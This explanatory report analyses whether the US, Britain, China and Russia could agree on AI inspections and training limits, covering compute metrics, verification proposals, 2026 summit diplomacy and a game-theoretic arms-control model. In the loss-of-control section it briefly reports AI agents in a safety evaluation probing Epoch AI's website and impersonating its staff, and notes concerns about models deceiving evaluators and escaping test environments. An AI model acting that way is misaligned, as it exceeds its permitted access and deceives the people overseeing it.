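# Could the United States, Britain, China and Russia agree on AI inspections and limits on AI development?

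## What such an agreement would contain

An agreement to limit AI development would be a form of arms control. Each state that signed it would promise not to create AI beyond some level of capability, and would let the others check that it was not doing so in secret. The promise would cover frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work that produces them. Companies in the United States and China do most of that work, and Britain and Russia do much less. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a 2026 column by Lee and Hedlin on the US-China talks, cites a Stanford count of 59 notable models from American developers in 2025 and one from British developers. But Britain and Russia have nuclear weapons, and either can veto UN Security Council action against a state that violates the agreement. As of December 2026, no agreement among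 the four countries provides for AI inspections or limits on AI development.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides any such agreement into three parts: rules that state what the parties promise, an institution that settles disputes and penalises breaches, and verification, the technical means of giving one party justified confidence that another is keeping the agreement. The paper compares the verification measures in eight published proposals. Seven would put inspectors inside data centres, the buildings that house AI chips, and seven would keep a register of where the chips are. The proposals give more detail on monitoring chips that a state has reported than on finding chips that it has hidden.

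### Training, running and counting

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers feed the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly each time the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers train the network on an enormous and varied body of data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the result, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems.

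A finished model is a file of weights, and running it, whether to answer a question or carry out a long task, is called inference. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in training, although developers have lately got much better results by letting models work longer on each problem. Training a frontier model takes a large industrial effort, but anyone with the file and enough chips can run it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) therefore want to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control inference as well, which would require more invasive measures.

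The need for so many chips comes from the amount of arithmetic. Compute is the general word for computing work or capacity, and FLOP is the unit of work: one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. NVIDIA (2024) lists its H100 chip at 2,000 trillion such operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic with a shortcut that skips some of the calculations, and half that without it, or about 10¹⁵. Real training runs fall well short of the listed speed because chips wait for memory and for one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes of a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts typical use at 30–50% of the peak. At 40%, a run on 10,000 H100s lasting 100 days comes to:

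10,000 chips × 100 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

One H100 would need about 2,700 years to do the same. The largest training run known to Epoch AI by mid-2026, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly fourteen times as much as the example. A run that size would take 100,000 H100s nearly five months.

The count depends partly on the precision of the arithmetic. If the developer in the example switched to less precise 8-bit arithmetic, the same chips could do about twice as many operations in the same time, and Epoch AI's database does not adjust for this. A treaty might set a compute threshold, which is an amount of training compute above which a run needs notice or permission or is forbidden. It would then have to specify which operations count toward the threshold.

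FLOP measures work done, so analysts need a different unit to compare the capacity of chip stocks. They usually use the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100-equivalents. The unit is rough because it is based on specifications and leaves out memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when its 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold.

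Negotiators keep returning to chips because the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are hard to see and easy to copy. Chips are physical objects that draw a lot of power, and nearly all of the advanced ones come from a single manufacturer, TSMC, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains. But AI development is already becoming less dependent on big sites. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points to methods that spread training across several data centres, and to distillation, in which developers train a cheap model on the outputs of a stronger one.

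### From incident warnings to a halt

The mildest agreement is a promise to warn the others when something goes wrong, such as an AI system breaking into a foreign network, and it doesn't limit development. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for such warnings. A state that joins this kind of agreement can no longer keep quiet about its own accidents, and its government has to get information from its own companies before it can warn a rival. Lee and Hedlin point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and that in China several agencies share the oversight.

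Bans on particular uses take a military or political option away from a state. In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work. A state under such a ban may still build the most capable models it can. This makes the ban easier to accept but much harder to check, because the same model can draft a memo or pick a target, and satellite images cannot show whether an officer still approves each strike.

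Advance notice of large training runs is the first step that directly affects AI development. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, outlined how this could work in its June 2025 brief *Verification of Frontier AI*. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the computing would confirm the notice before releasing the chips. States would give up no capability, but they would lose secrecy about who is training what and when, giving rivals an early hint of the next model. The board does not consider self-reporting a substitute for outside oversight, and it warns that developers could rent computing capacity in another country to avoid location-based checks.

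A state that accepts a cap on training gives up capability and some control over who enters its most valuable buildings. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises a detailed example, the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario. In it, Washington and Beijing agree in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence. They halt frontier work in 2035, once AI matches top human experts, and resume it in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train only in audited clusters. Inspections on this scale face a transparency-security trade-off, because access sufficient to prove compliance may also reveal secrets whose exposure would weaken the inspected state. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, even a data centre's location or capacity could reveal strategically sensitive information.

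Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects models to keep improving under a cap on compute because developers would still find better data and algorithms. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimate that, on past trends, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, after three years, a training run that stayed under the cap could match one that would have needed 27 times as much compute when the cap began.

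This is why the most demanding type of agreement would halt research as well. Scher and colleagues would ban large training runs and the narrow band of research that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Existing models could keep running, and work on specialised systems such as self-driving cars could continue. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, and they would monitor these people through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblower programmes. They acknowledge that states would forgo useful AI, perhaps for decades, that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections might leak secrets, and that a government could use the systems for tracking researchers and chips for authoritarian ends.

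### Why want limits, and why not stop first

Governments have at least three reasons to consider accepting some inspections and limits. One is misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and that criminals and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological or chemical weapons.

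Another is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. In February 2026 the same report judged that systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. Small failures of containment have happened since, including one in October 2026, when AI agents undergoing a safety evaluation by another organisation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, though they reached no private data. In a September 2026 interview with The Indian Express, *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the analyst Poe Zhao described a non-binding Chinese framework that names similar concerns, including models improving themselves, deceiving their evaluators and breaking out of test environments.

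The remaining reason is strategic surprise. If one power suddenly gained an AI capability that undermined another's nuclear deterrent, the weaker side might feel pressure to strike early. Both sides could worry about this without believing that AI might escape human control.

These worries have not made anyone willing to stop alone. Trump told reporters after the September 2026 summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because America was ahead (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). His second remark shows how hard it is for the country that is behind to propose restraint first, because the proposal looks like a way of catching up.

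It is unclear how long the leading country could pause alone before a rival caught up. Trump put the American lead at a year or more. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into a US pause, and that if both countries paused without wider enforcement, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Catching up takes longer in Gan's model, where the follower starts six months behind but initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. Once the leader stops, the follower gains less from those ideas as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up. The model's inputs are assumptions chosen for illustration, so the 12 months is not a forecast. It is believable that catching up would take longer than the initial gap, but the leader would still gain only a delay. A follower that paused alone would have no lead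 to lose and would fall further behind.

### Three questions inside "feasible"

Whether the parties want a deal, whether they could check compliance and whether the deal would last are separate questions. Scher and colleagues, for instance, believe their proposed agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in late 2025, but they say the political will for it did not exist.

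In Gan's model, both countries would prefer a deal in which both show restraint to a race, because each would face less risk of catastrophe and spend less on development without falling behind the other. But a race is still a stable outcome, because a government that expects its rival to race does best by racing too.

Checking compliance is partly an engineering problem. The parties have to monitor declared sites (the data centres and laboratories that each has reported and opened to monitoring) and find covert projects that breach the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only the technical side, setting aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections. As violations come to need less compute, they expect the search for hidden chips to be the first check to fail. Gan finds that cooperation can hold only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country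 gains from the agreement, so a cheaper inspection method could persuade an otherwise unwilling government to join.

A deal that both sides want and can verify may still become unsustainable over time. Compute keeps growing during a pause, which shortens breakout time, the time a party would need to gain the forbidden capability once it starts violating the agreement. In Gan's example, a follower that needs 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start of the pause needs less than six months after two years, and voluntary cooperation can no longer be sustained after about 19 months.

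Governments may also disagree about when the limits should end. Finke reviewed earlier arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, and found none that specifies conditions for ending the whole agreement. Most instead cover what happens when one state wants to leave. An AI agreement would probably need more than withdrawal terms, because states could accept the same limits for different reasons. A government worried about unemployment would want different evidence that the limits could safely be lifted than one worried about losing control of its AI systems.

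## What the four governments have accepted and refused

In September 2026, the United States and China both published commitments to a dialogue between officials and a channel for reporting incidents. These are the firmest commitments on AI risk between any of the four governments. Later announcements, including the one about keeping humans in charge of military decisions, are based on what one side told journalists. Britain wants a much wider agreement and has offered to broker it. Russia joined the United States and China for a three-way summit in November, but the leaders left AI out of their declaration.

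### From Beijing in May to Washington in September

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit refers to "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", which commits neither government to anything on AI. The following week, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, the South China Morning Post reported.

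The first round of talks took four months to arrange. According to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), officials met shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September, while Trump was still publicly rejecting AI guardrails. At the White House, Xi asked for safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

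After the visit, both governments published the results in nearly identical words, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to establish a channel for AI incidents. The White House promised the next round of talks "by November", and China's State Council "in November".

The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But the State Council kept writing "AI", as did the state news agency, Xinhua, in *Urgent* (2026). The discrepancy is small, but it shows that one government's account of what both agreed can be unreliable even on a point that anyone can check. Trump's officials also use "super intelligence"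 for all AI, so a treaty banning superintelligence in the narrower sense that Scher and colleagues use would have to define the word.

The incident channel is still mostly a promise. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In November, The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*) reported that the two sides had agreed only "in principle to explore" such a mechanism, which is weaker than the wording both governments had published. By early December, neither government had announced whether the channel was working, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Hà Nội Mới (*MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng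 về AI với Trung Quốc*).

In September the United States and China also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, as Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported. Officers and defence officials held working-group meetings in Washington and Shanghai in November. The memorandum was still unfinished that month, partly because of disagreements inside the US administration, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). An agreement that lets foreign inspectors into data centres would surely take much longer than this memorandum on avoiding accidents.

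### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American preparations on AI, set out what Washington expected (HeadTopics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). Besides incident alerts, he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Sharing test methods could eventually help with verification, since both sides would need to agree on how to measure what a model can do. But Bessent did not offer China access to any American model or laboratory.

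Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC about the understanding on military AI, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him giving two different standards. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the first standard but perhaps not the second.

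No written statement from the talks includes the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In its own account of the meeting, China called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but left out the military detail that Bessent gave. A negotiator could not hold China to Bessent's version on the basis of an American television interview, although China may well accept it.

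A better-documented precedent dates from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* reports that China did not sign a non-binding text with much the same pledge at a conference in Seoul two months earlier, although 60 of the roughly 100 countries present adopted it. Two events are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that the United States and China might find it easier to settle terms between themselves first.

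Promises of this kind also leave both armed forces a lot of room to expand their use of AI. On 30 September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the US military's use of AI and drones (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). The plan is compatible with the Shenzhen understanding as long as a person approves each major operation, even if machines carry it out.

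Trump has described his agreement with Xi on AI guardrails in several ways, without naming a rule. In an NBC interview after the meeting, he favoured "at least minimum guardrails" and said the two leaders had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports only that the two agreed that having guardrails was good, without the word "minimum". Back in Washington the next day, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided the regulations did not destroy trillions of dollars of value.

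### What Washington refuses

On the day he met Xi, Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA ‘sob controle humano’* contrasts the speech with Xi's appeal for coordination. The speech is hard to reconcile with "joint guardrails", unless Trump objects mainly to rules that an international body would write and is more open to rules he negotiates with Xi himself.

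American behaviour elsewhere fits that reading. When all 193 UN member states met in Geneva in July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Washington has put more effort into Pax Silica, its own group of 24 signatories that works to secure supplies of chips and rare earths. Washington would probably be less willing to accept a UN-run inspectorate than a team of American and Chinese inspectors.

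The United States would still object to development limits under either kind of inspectorate. After Shenzhen, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent called military AI and the technology race "two very different" matters and insisted that the United States must stay ahead. A cap on training would directly conflict with that aim, unlike the measures Trump has accepted.

US domestic policy is consistent with this. Under an executive order Trump signed in June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or advance clearance, as Tanner and colleagues explain. Officials would therefore see a model only after training, and only if the company agrees. Even the mildest development measure, advance notice of large training runs, would require Washington to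 demand information from US companies that it currently chooses not to require.

Congress could change this, though perhaps not by moving toward a deal with Beijing. Trump's Republicans lost control of Congress in the November elections. One Democratic representative, Yassamin Ansari, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. But the Senate Democratic leader, Charles Schumer, called Trump's summit with Xi and Vladimir Putin "a historic embarrassment". A treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, including votes from some senators who want AI limits but distrust any bargain with China and Russia.

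### What Beijing asks for

Xi has publicly asked for less than Trump suggests. Trump said in September that China wanted to stop American progress. In Shenzhen, Xi asked for stronger communication and coordination to prevent AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's account, quoted in Veja. These requests would not limit how capable a model may become or how much compute a developer may use.

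China is promoting AI development abroad. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing proposed in 2025 and expects to host. China's planning agency also released an action plan for international cooperation that covers computing, open ecosystems and security governance. Countries presumably sign up to gain access to AI. If Beijing accepted a strict cap on new models, it would have less to offer them.

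A serious agreement would also burden China because its companies tend to publish their models. Infostart's *A brit titkosszolgálat feje az MI miatt aggódik* (2026) reports that in a speech in Doha on 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, described Chinese laboratories as leaders in open-weight AI, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. The agreement would have to restrict the release of the most capable models, because inspectors cannot monitor a model that is already on computers around the world. That restriction would interfere with how Chinese developers spread their technology, and it would affect American companies much less if they sell access to models kept on their own servers.

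China's established position in nuclear talks is that the United States and Russia should make substantial cuts before asking it to accept limits. China has an estimated 600 or more warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control On Agenda*. China also has less AI compute than the United States, so its negotiators could make nearly the same argument about AI limits. But Washington wants China in the nuclear talks and has shown no wish to cap AI, so China has less to gain by holding out on AI.

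### Chips as a bargaining issue

The United States already limits AI development in China through export controls, but accepts no matching limit on its own. Washington bars Chinese buyers from the most advanced American AI chips. The best they can buy is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, and only under licence. These rules did not stop Chinese companies from renting computing power on American chips in data centres outside China. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to restrict that access. Beijing warned the next day that it would take countermeasures if Washington went ahead.

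Neither side seems to have made chip controls part of the AI talks. Beijing did not mention them in its account of the Shenzhen meeting. Zhu Feng, a specialist in international relations at Nanjing University, told The Straits Times that the omission was unsurprising given Beijing's emphasis on the overall direction of relations. Keeping the two issues separate probably made the September agreement easier, because officials could set up an incident channel without settling a dispute about trade and military power. The issues could not stay separate in negotiations on a cap, because China would hardly let inspectors count its chips to enforce a shared limit while the United States also restricted its chip supply.

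So relief from export controls is the obvious thing for Beijing to ask for, though it is unclear how much that relief is worth. Bessent said that Chinese customers had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators also expect American restrictions to speed up self-sufficiency. Both accounts are self-serving, since Bessent was defending the controls and the commentators were trying to show that they don't work. If demand is in fact low, though, offering China more H200s would win Washington few concessions, and it would have to offer chips that it considers much more dangerous.

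Easing US export controls on chips would make the agreement harder to check. Inspectors would have to find and count every additional advanced chip sold to China, and China would keep the chips if the agreement collapsed. Washington could reduce this risk by selling chips only to declared, monitored sites, which would give China a reason to declare its data centres. None of the four governments has publicly proposed such an exchange.

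China can also withhold exports. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by putting export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that many manufacturers need. In September 2026 Washington was still pressing for shipments to recover, according to Associated Press. The two governments have a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi are likely to discuss its future at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, their fourth meeting of 2026. Negotiating an AI agreement alongside these disputes could give each side more to offer, but a quarrel over tariffs could also make it fail.

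### Russia

Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, in the first summit of their three countries' leaders. Their "Declaration toward Peace" covers four broad areas: UN reform, fuel production, the immunity of state officials and nuclear risk (Lotz, 2026, *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*). The leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risk but set no timetable. Putin said afterwards that the declaration was not ambitious and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

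The procedural results may be more useful for AI. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three countries would continue to coordinate at working level, and Xi proposed that they hold regular high-level exchanges and set up a crisis-communication mechanism. Officials could add AI incidents to such a mechanism without starting a new negotiation, but it would not include Britain.

Russia's record on military AI gives little reason to expect it to welcome inspections. In December 2024, Russia and North Korea cast the only two votes against a UN General Assembly resolution affirming that international law applies to military AI and asking governments for their views, while 159 countries voted for it. Russia had also opposed a resolution on autonomous weapons a year earlier. Its diplomats argue that existing humanitarian law is enough and that any further discussion belongs in a long-running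 expert group in Geneva, where Russia can block a result because the group works by consensus.

Moscow is friendlier to AI cooperation with Beijing. Gulf Today (2026) reported that Xi and Putin included it in the long list of joint plans they issued on 20 May. In the text, reproduced in Consortium News' *The Russian-Chinese Communiqué* (2026), they describe their countries as important centres of power in a multipolar world. A Russian government that sees itself this way would place some value on joining talks as an equal, even though Russia is weak in AI. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think-tank, thought that Putin had gained credibility in Shenzhen simply by taking part.

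Russia is likely to want sanctions relief too, since Western sanctions bar most of its businesses from trading with the West. But Western governments imposed many of these sanctions over the war in Ukraine, and lifting them in exchange for Russia's signature on an AI treaty would meet fierce resistance in Europe. Britain would also be negotiating with a government that MI6's chief accuses of sabotage and assassination attempts across Europe, which Russia denies.

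### Britain

Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister since July 2026, is the only one of the four countries' leaders campaigning for a global AI agreement. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he offered Britain as an honest broker in September. He wants leaders to approve a "Manchester Compact" when Britain hosts the G20 summit on 27–28 November 2027. All four governments belong to the G20, so no one would have to decide whether to invite Russia.

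The compact would have four parts, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*: humans would keep control of AI systems and be able to intervene; developers would disclose risks and report incidents; independent experts would assess how well companies manage those risks; and the public would share in the benefits. The experts would check companies, though The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* describes one of Burnham's principles as "independent verification of development", which could be mistaken for arms control. None of the four parts gives one state the right to inspect another, caps training or bans superintelligence.

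Burnham's warnings are stronger than the proposal. At a parliamentary committee on 30 November, Burnham read out part of a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The institute thought, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. It saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. A government that fully accepted this would have grounds to ask for limits on development, at least until the techniques improved. Burnham may have decided that asking for limits would lose US support at the start.

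Britain had earlier also sought to bring other countries together without breaking with Washington. It hosted the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the United States and China both signed a declaration recognising that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the closing statement, but Britain and the United States refused. British officials said the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

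The British government is now prioritising an international agreement over a dedicated AI law at home, despite pressure from members of parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A common standard would spare companies from following two sets of rules. But Britain would be a stronger broker if it already required inspections at home.

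For now, Britain can offer expertise. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international technical standards before the Miami summit, and Burnham has offered the institute's help in evaluating companies' models. Its budget is £80 million a year, while companies worldwide spend roughly $2 trillion a year on AI, by Metreweli's figure. The institute could help design tests that all parties trust, but it is too small to inspect the world's data centres.

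Metreweli has also listed what Britain thinks the West can agree on with Beijing: crisis hotlines, incident reporting, testing and evaluation, and a shared understanding that humans must stay in control (*UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril*, 2026). According to Wickham's *UK MI6 chief urges crisis hotlines to address 'unprecedented' AI danger*, Metreweli said that the Chinese government "has a valuable voice" on these risks. Intelligence chiefs rarely say this publicly about a main target of their spying. The items closely match what Bessent and Xi have already endorsed, so Britain could probably join the US-China arrangements without much argument. This list also omits limits on AI development.

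### Who has the compute, and who would lose it

The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to UN scientific panel figures cited by Tanner and colleagues. Britain and Russia share the remaining 10% with every other country. The count leaves out smaller sites and any that a government has hidden. It also doesn't record who uses each machine, so China's share understates the computing power available to Chinese companies that rent American chips in third countries.

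The last two columns of the table are inferences from the governments' positions, because none of the four has published its terms for a cap.

| | Share of compute in the 500 largest AI supercomputers | Main loss under a training cap | Likely request in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 75% | The advantage of training larger models than anyone else | Strong proof that China has no covert project |
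| China | About 15% | The chance to overtake the United States | Relief from chip controls, and larger cuts by the United States |
| Britain | Part of the remaining 10% | Some frontier research, including work at London-based Google DeepMind | A role in testing models and writing the standards |
| Russia | Part of the remaining 10% | A future option more than a present capability | Equal status and relief from sanctions |

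How much each side loses depends heavily on how the negotiators write the cap. Suppose the 500 supercomputers hold 100 units of compute, 75 of them American and 15 Chinese, and the agreement limits how many units each country may use to train frontier models. An equal ceiling of 15 units would bar the United States from using 60 of its units, or 80% of its stock, for this training, while China could go on using everything it has. If both countries had to halve their use, the United States could use 37.5 units and China 7.5, and the American advantage would still be five to one. A freeze at current levels would take nothing from either country today but would stop China from catching up by building more data centres.

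China's position in the nuclear talks suggests that it would argue for the equal ceiling, and the United States would presumably prefer the freeze. These numbers overstate the loss, because chips barred from training can still run existing models and earn money. That matters most to the United States, which would have the most chips to put to other uses.

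## Testing whether a bargain exists

Any cap on training would require the four countries to give something up, and they will accept one only if they expect to get more in return. Arms control usually offers some gain, because rivals who arm against each other both spend heavily and may end up no stronger relative to each other than when they began. They could agree to keep the original balance and save the money, but they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) uses a mathematical model to explain why.

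Coe and Vaynman consider fear of secret cheating an incomplete explanation, though a common one, for why states fail to agree on arms limits, because a state that isn't cheating can prove it by letting the other side look. Governments often refuse inspections because inspectors who come for forbidden weapons see other secrets too. Iraq refused for this reason in the 1990s, even after suspending its weapons programmes.

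### How the model works

Player A monitors player B, which might arm. In each period, A either takes costly action against B or offers B a share of whatever they are disputing. The costly action can be a war, a limited strike, sanctions or an arms build-up of A's own. If B accepts, it then decides whether to invest in new arms, an investment that may not succeed in that period. A sees at once if B succeeds, but has only some chance of noticing an attempt that hasn't yet worked. A never raises a false alarm, which is a generous assumption because real inspectors do.

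Without a deal, B arms, because a stronger B can demand better terms. Under a deal, B doesn't arm, in exchange for better terms than it could otherwise get, and A withdraws those terms if it catches B cheating. In an AI agreement, the forbidden weapon would be a model above the agreed limit, and the better terms might be access to chips or lower tariffs.

When country A monitors country B under a deal, the deal has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that A must be likely enough to catch cheating that B would not try it. The security requirement is that A must not learn so much from monitoring that it would do better to exploit the information than to keep the deal. Giving inspectors more access makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder, which is called the transparency-security trade-off.

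### Deals without inspectors

Some deals need no access at all, because national technical means are enough, as they were for the large warships that the great powers limited between the world wars. Coe and Vaynman show that such a deal is possible only if:

d[l + t(1 − l)]S ≥ −k + d·l·G

- d is the discount factor, the weight a state gives to the next period compared with this one.
- l is the chance that cheating succeeds within a period.
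- t is the chance that A detects cheating that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the surplus, the total that the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war.
- k is the cost of cheating for one period.
- G is B's gain from success, compared with what B would get if A caught and punished it.

The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating. A can offer at most S, because it would be better off with no deal if it gave away more. B loses the reward if its cheating succeeds, because success is public, or if the attempt fails and A detects it. The right side is what B expects to gain from cheating, minus the cost of trying.

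This example uses d = 0.9, l = 0.2, k = 0.05 and S = 1, which are illustrative values, not estimates for AI. The left side becomes 0.18 + 0.72t. If G is 2, the right side is 0.31, so the detection chance t has to be at least 0.13 ÷ 0.72, or about 0.18. If G is 4, t has to be at least about 0.68. If G is 6, t would have to be at least about 1.18, which is impossible. The example holds S fixed for simplicity. In the full model, S and G both depend on how B fares under punishment, so changing one would normally change the other.

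The United States and China could both cheat, so each would have to monitor the other. Coe and Vaynman work out this case in an online appendix. The condition for a bargain is harder to meet because the same surplus has to reward two states for holding back. The table applies their formula to the same numbers, assuming both states are alike.

| Gain from successful cheating (G) | Detection chance needed if one state can cheat | Detection chance needed if both can cheat |
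|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.68 | None is high enough |
| 6 | None is high enough | None is high enough |

The failures in the table depend on l as well as on G. With l at 0.2, one attempt in five succeeds before the other side can react. Coe and Vaynman assume much shorter periods. If each period were a tenth as long, l would be 0.02, k would be 0.005 and d would be about 0.99. A detection chance of about 0.10 per period would then be enough if only one state can cheat and G is 6. At that rate, monitors would catch about two in three projects that run for ten periods. A large prize is therefore much less of a problem if monitors can find a covert project well before it finishes, so breakout time matters as much as the size of the prize.

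### Deals with inspectors

If satellites and spies can't detect cheating with the necessary probability, B can raise the chance of detection by letting inspectors in. The inequality keeps the same form, but t is higher. S and G may also change, because A could now punish cheating with an attack that uses what the inspectors learned.

A could also use that knowledge against B even if B has kept its word. B, in turn, has a new way out of the deal: it can expel the inspectors and then arm openly. B would give up secrecy, but A could no longer strike while B's sites are open. Each side will stay in the deal only if it gets at least as much from it as from its own way out. A deal is therefore possible only if what A and B would get from their ways out adds up to no more than the total there is to divide.

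A second set of invented numbers shows how little room there can be for a deal. Suppose the disputed issues are worth 1 in each period and d is 0.9, so their total value over time is 10. Without a deal, the two sides would end up in a conflict worth 6 to A and 3 to B, and successful cheating would raise B's 3 to 7, so S is 1 and G is 4. Under Coe and Vaynman's formula, a division of the 10 can keep both sides in the deal only if inspections raise the value of a conflict to A from 6 to no more than about 6.26. A deal therefore needs inspectors who have a roughly 0.7 chance of detecting cheating but reveal very little else. If they would reveal more, B has good reason to keep them out even if it is not cheating.

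A deal that requires both states to open up to inspection is impossible if the trade-off is too severe for either one. China's willingness to admit inspectors would not help if the United States had too much to lose from admitting them, and vice versa.

### How much an AI inspection would reveal

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse when the forbidden item is small, quick to make, spread over many sites, similar to something civilian, or kept in the same place as other secrets. They compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Inspectors can check production at a few large plants, but they might have to search many military bases for weapons work, because it is small in scale and easy to disguise as ordinary explosives testing.

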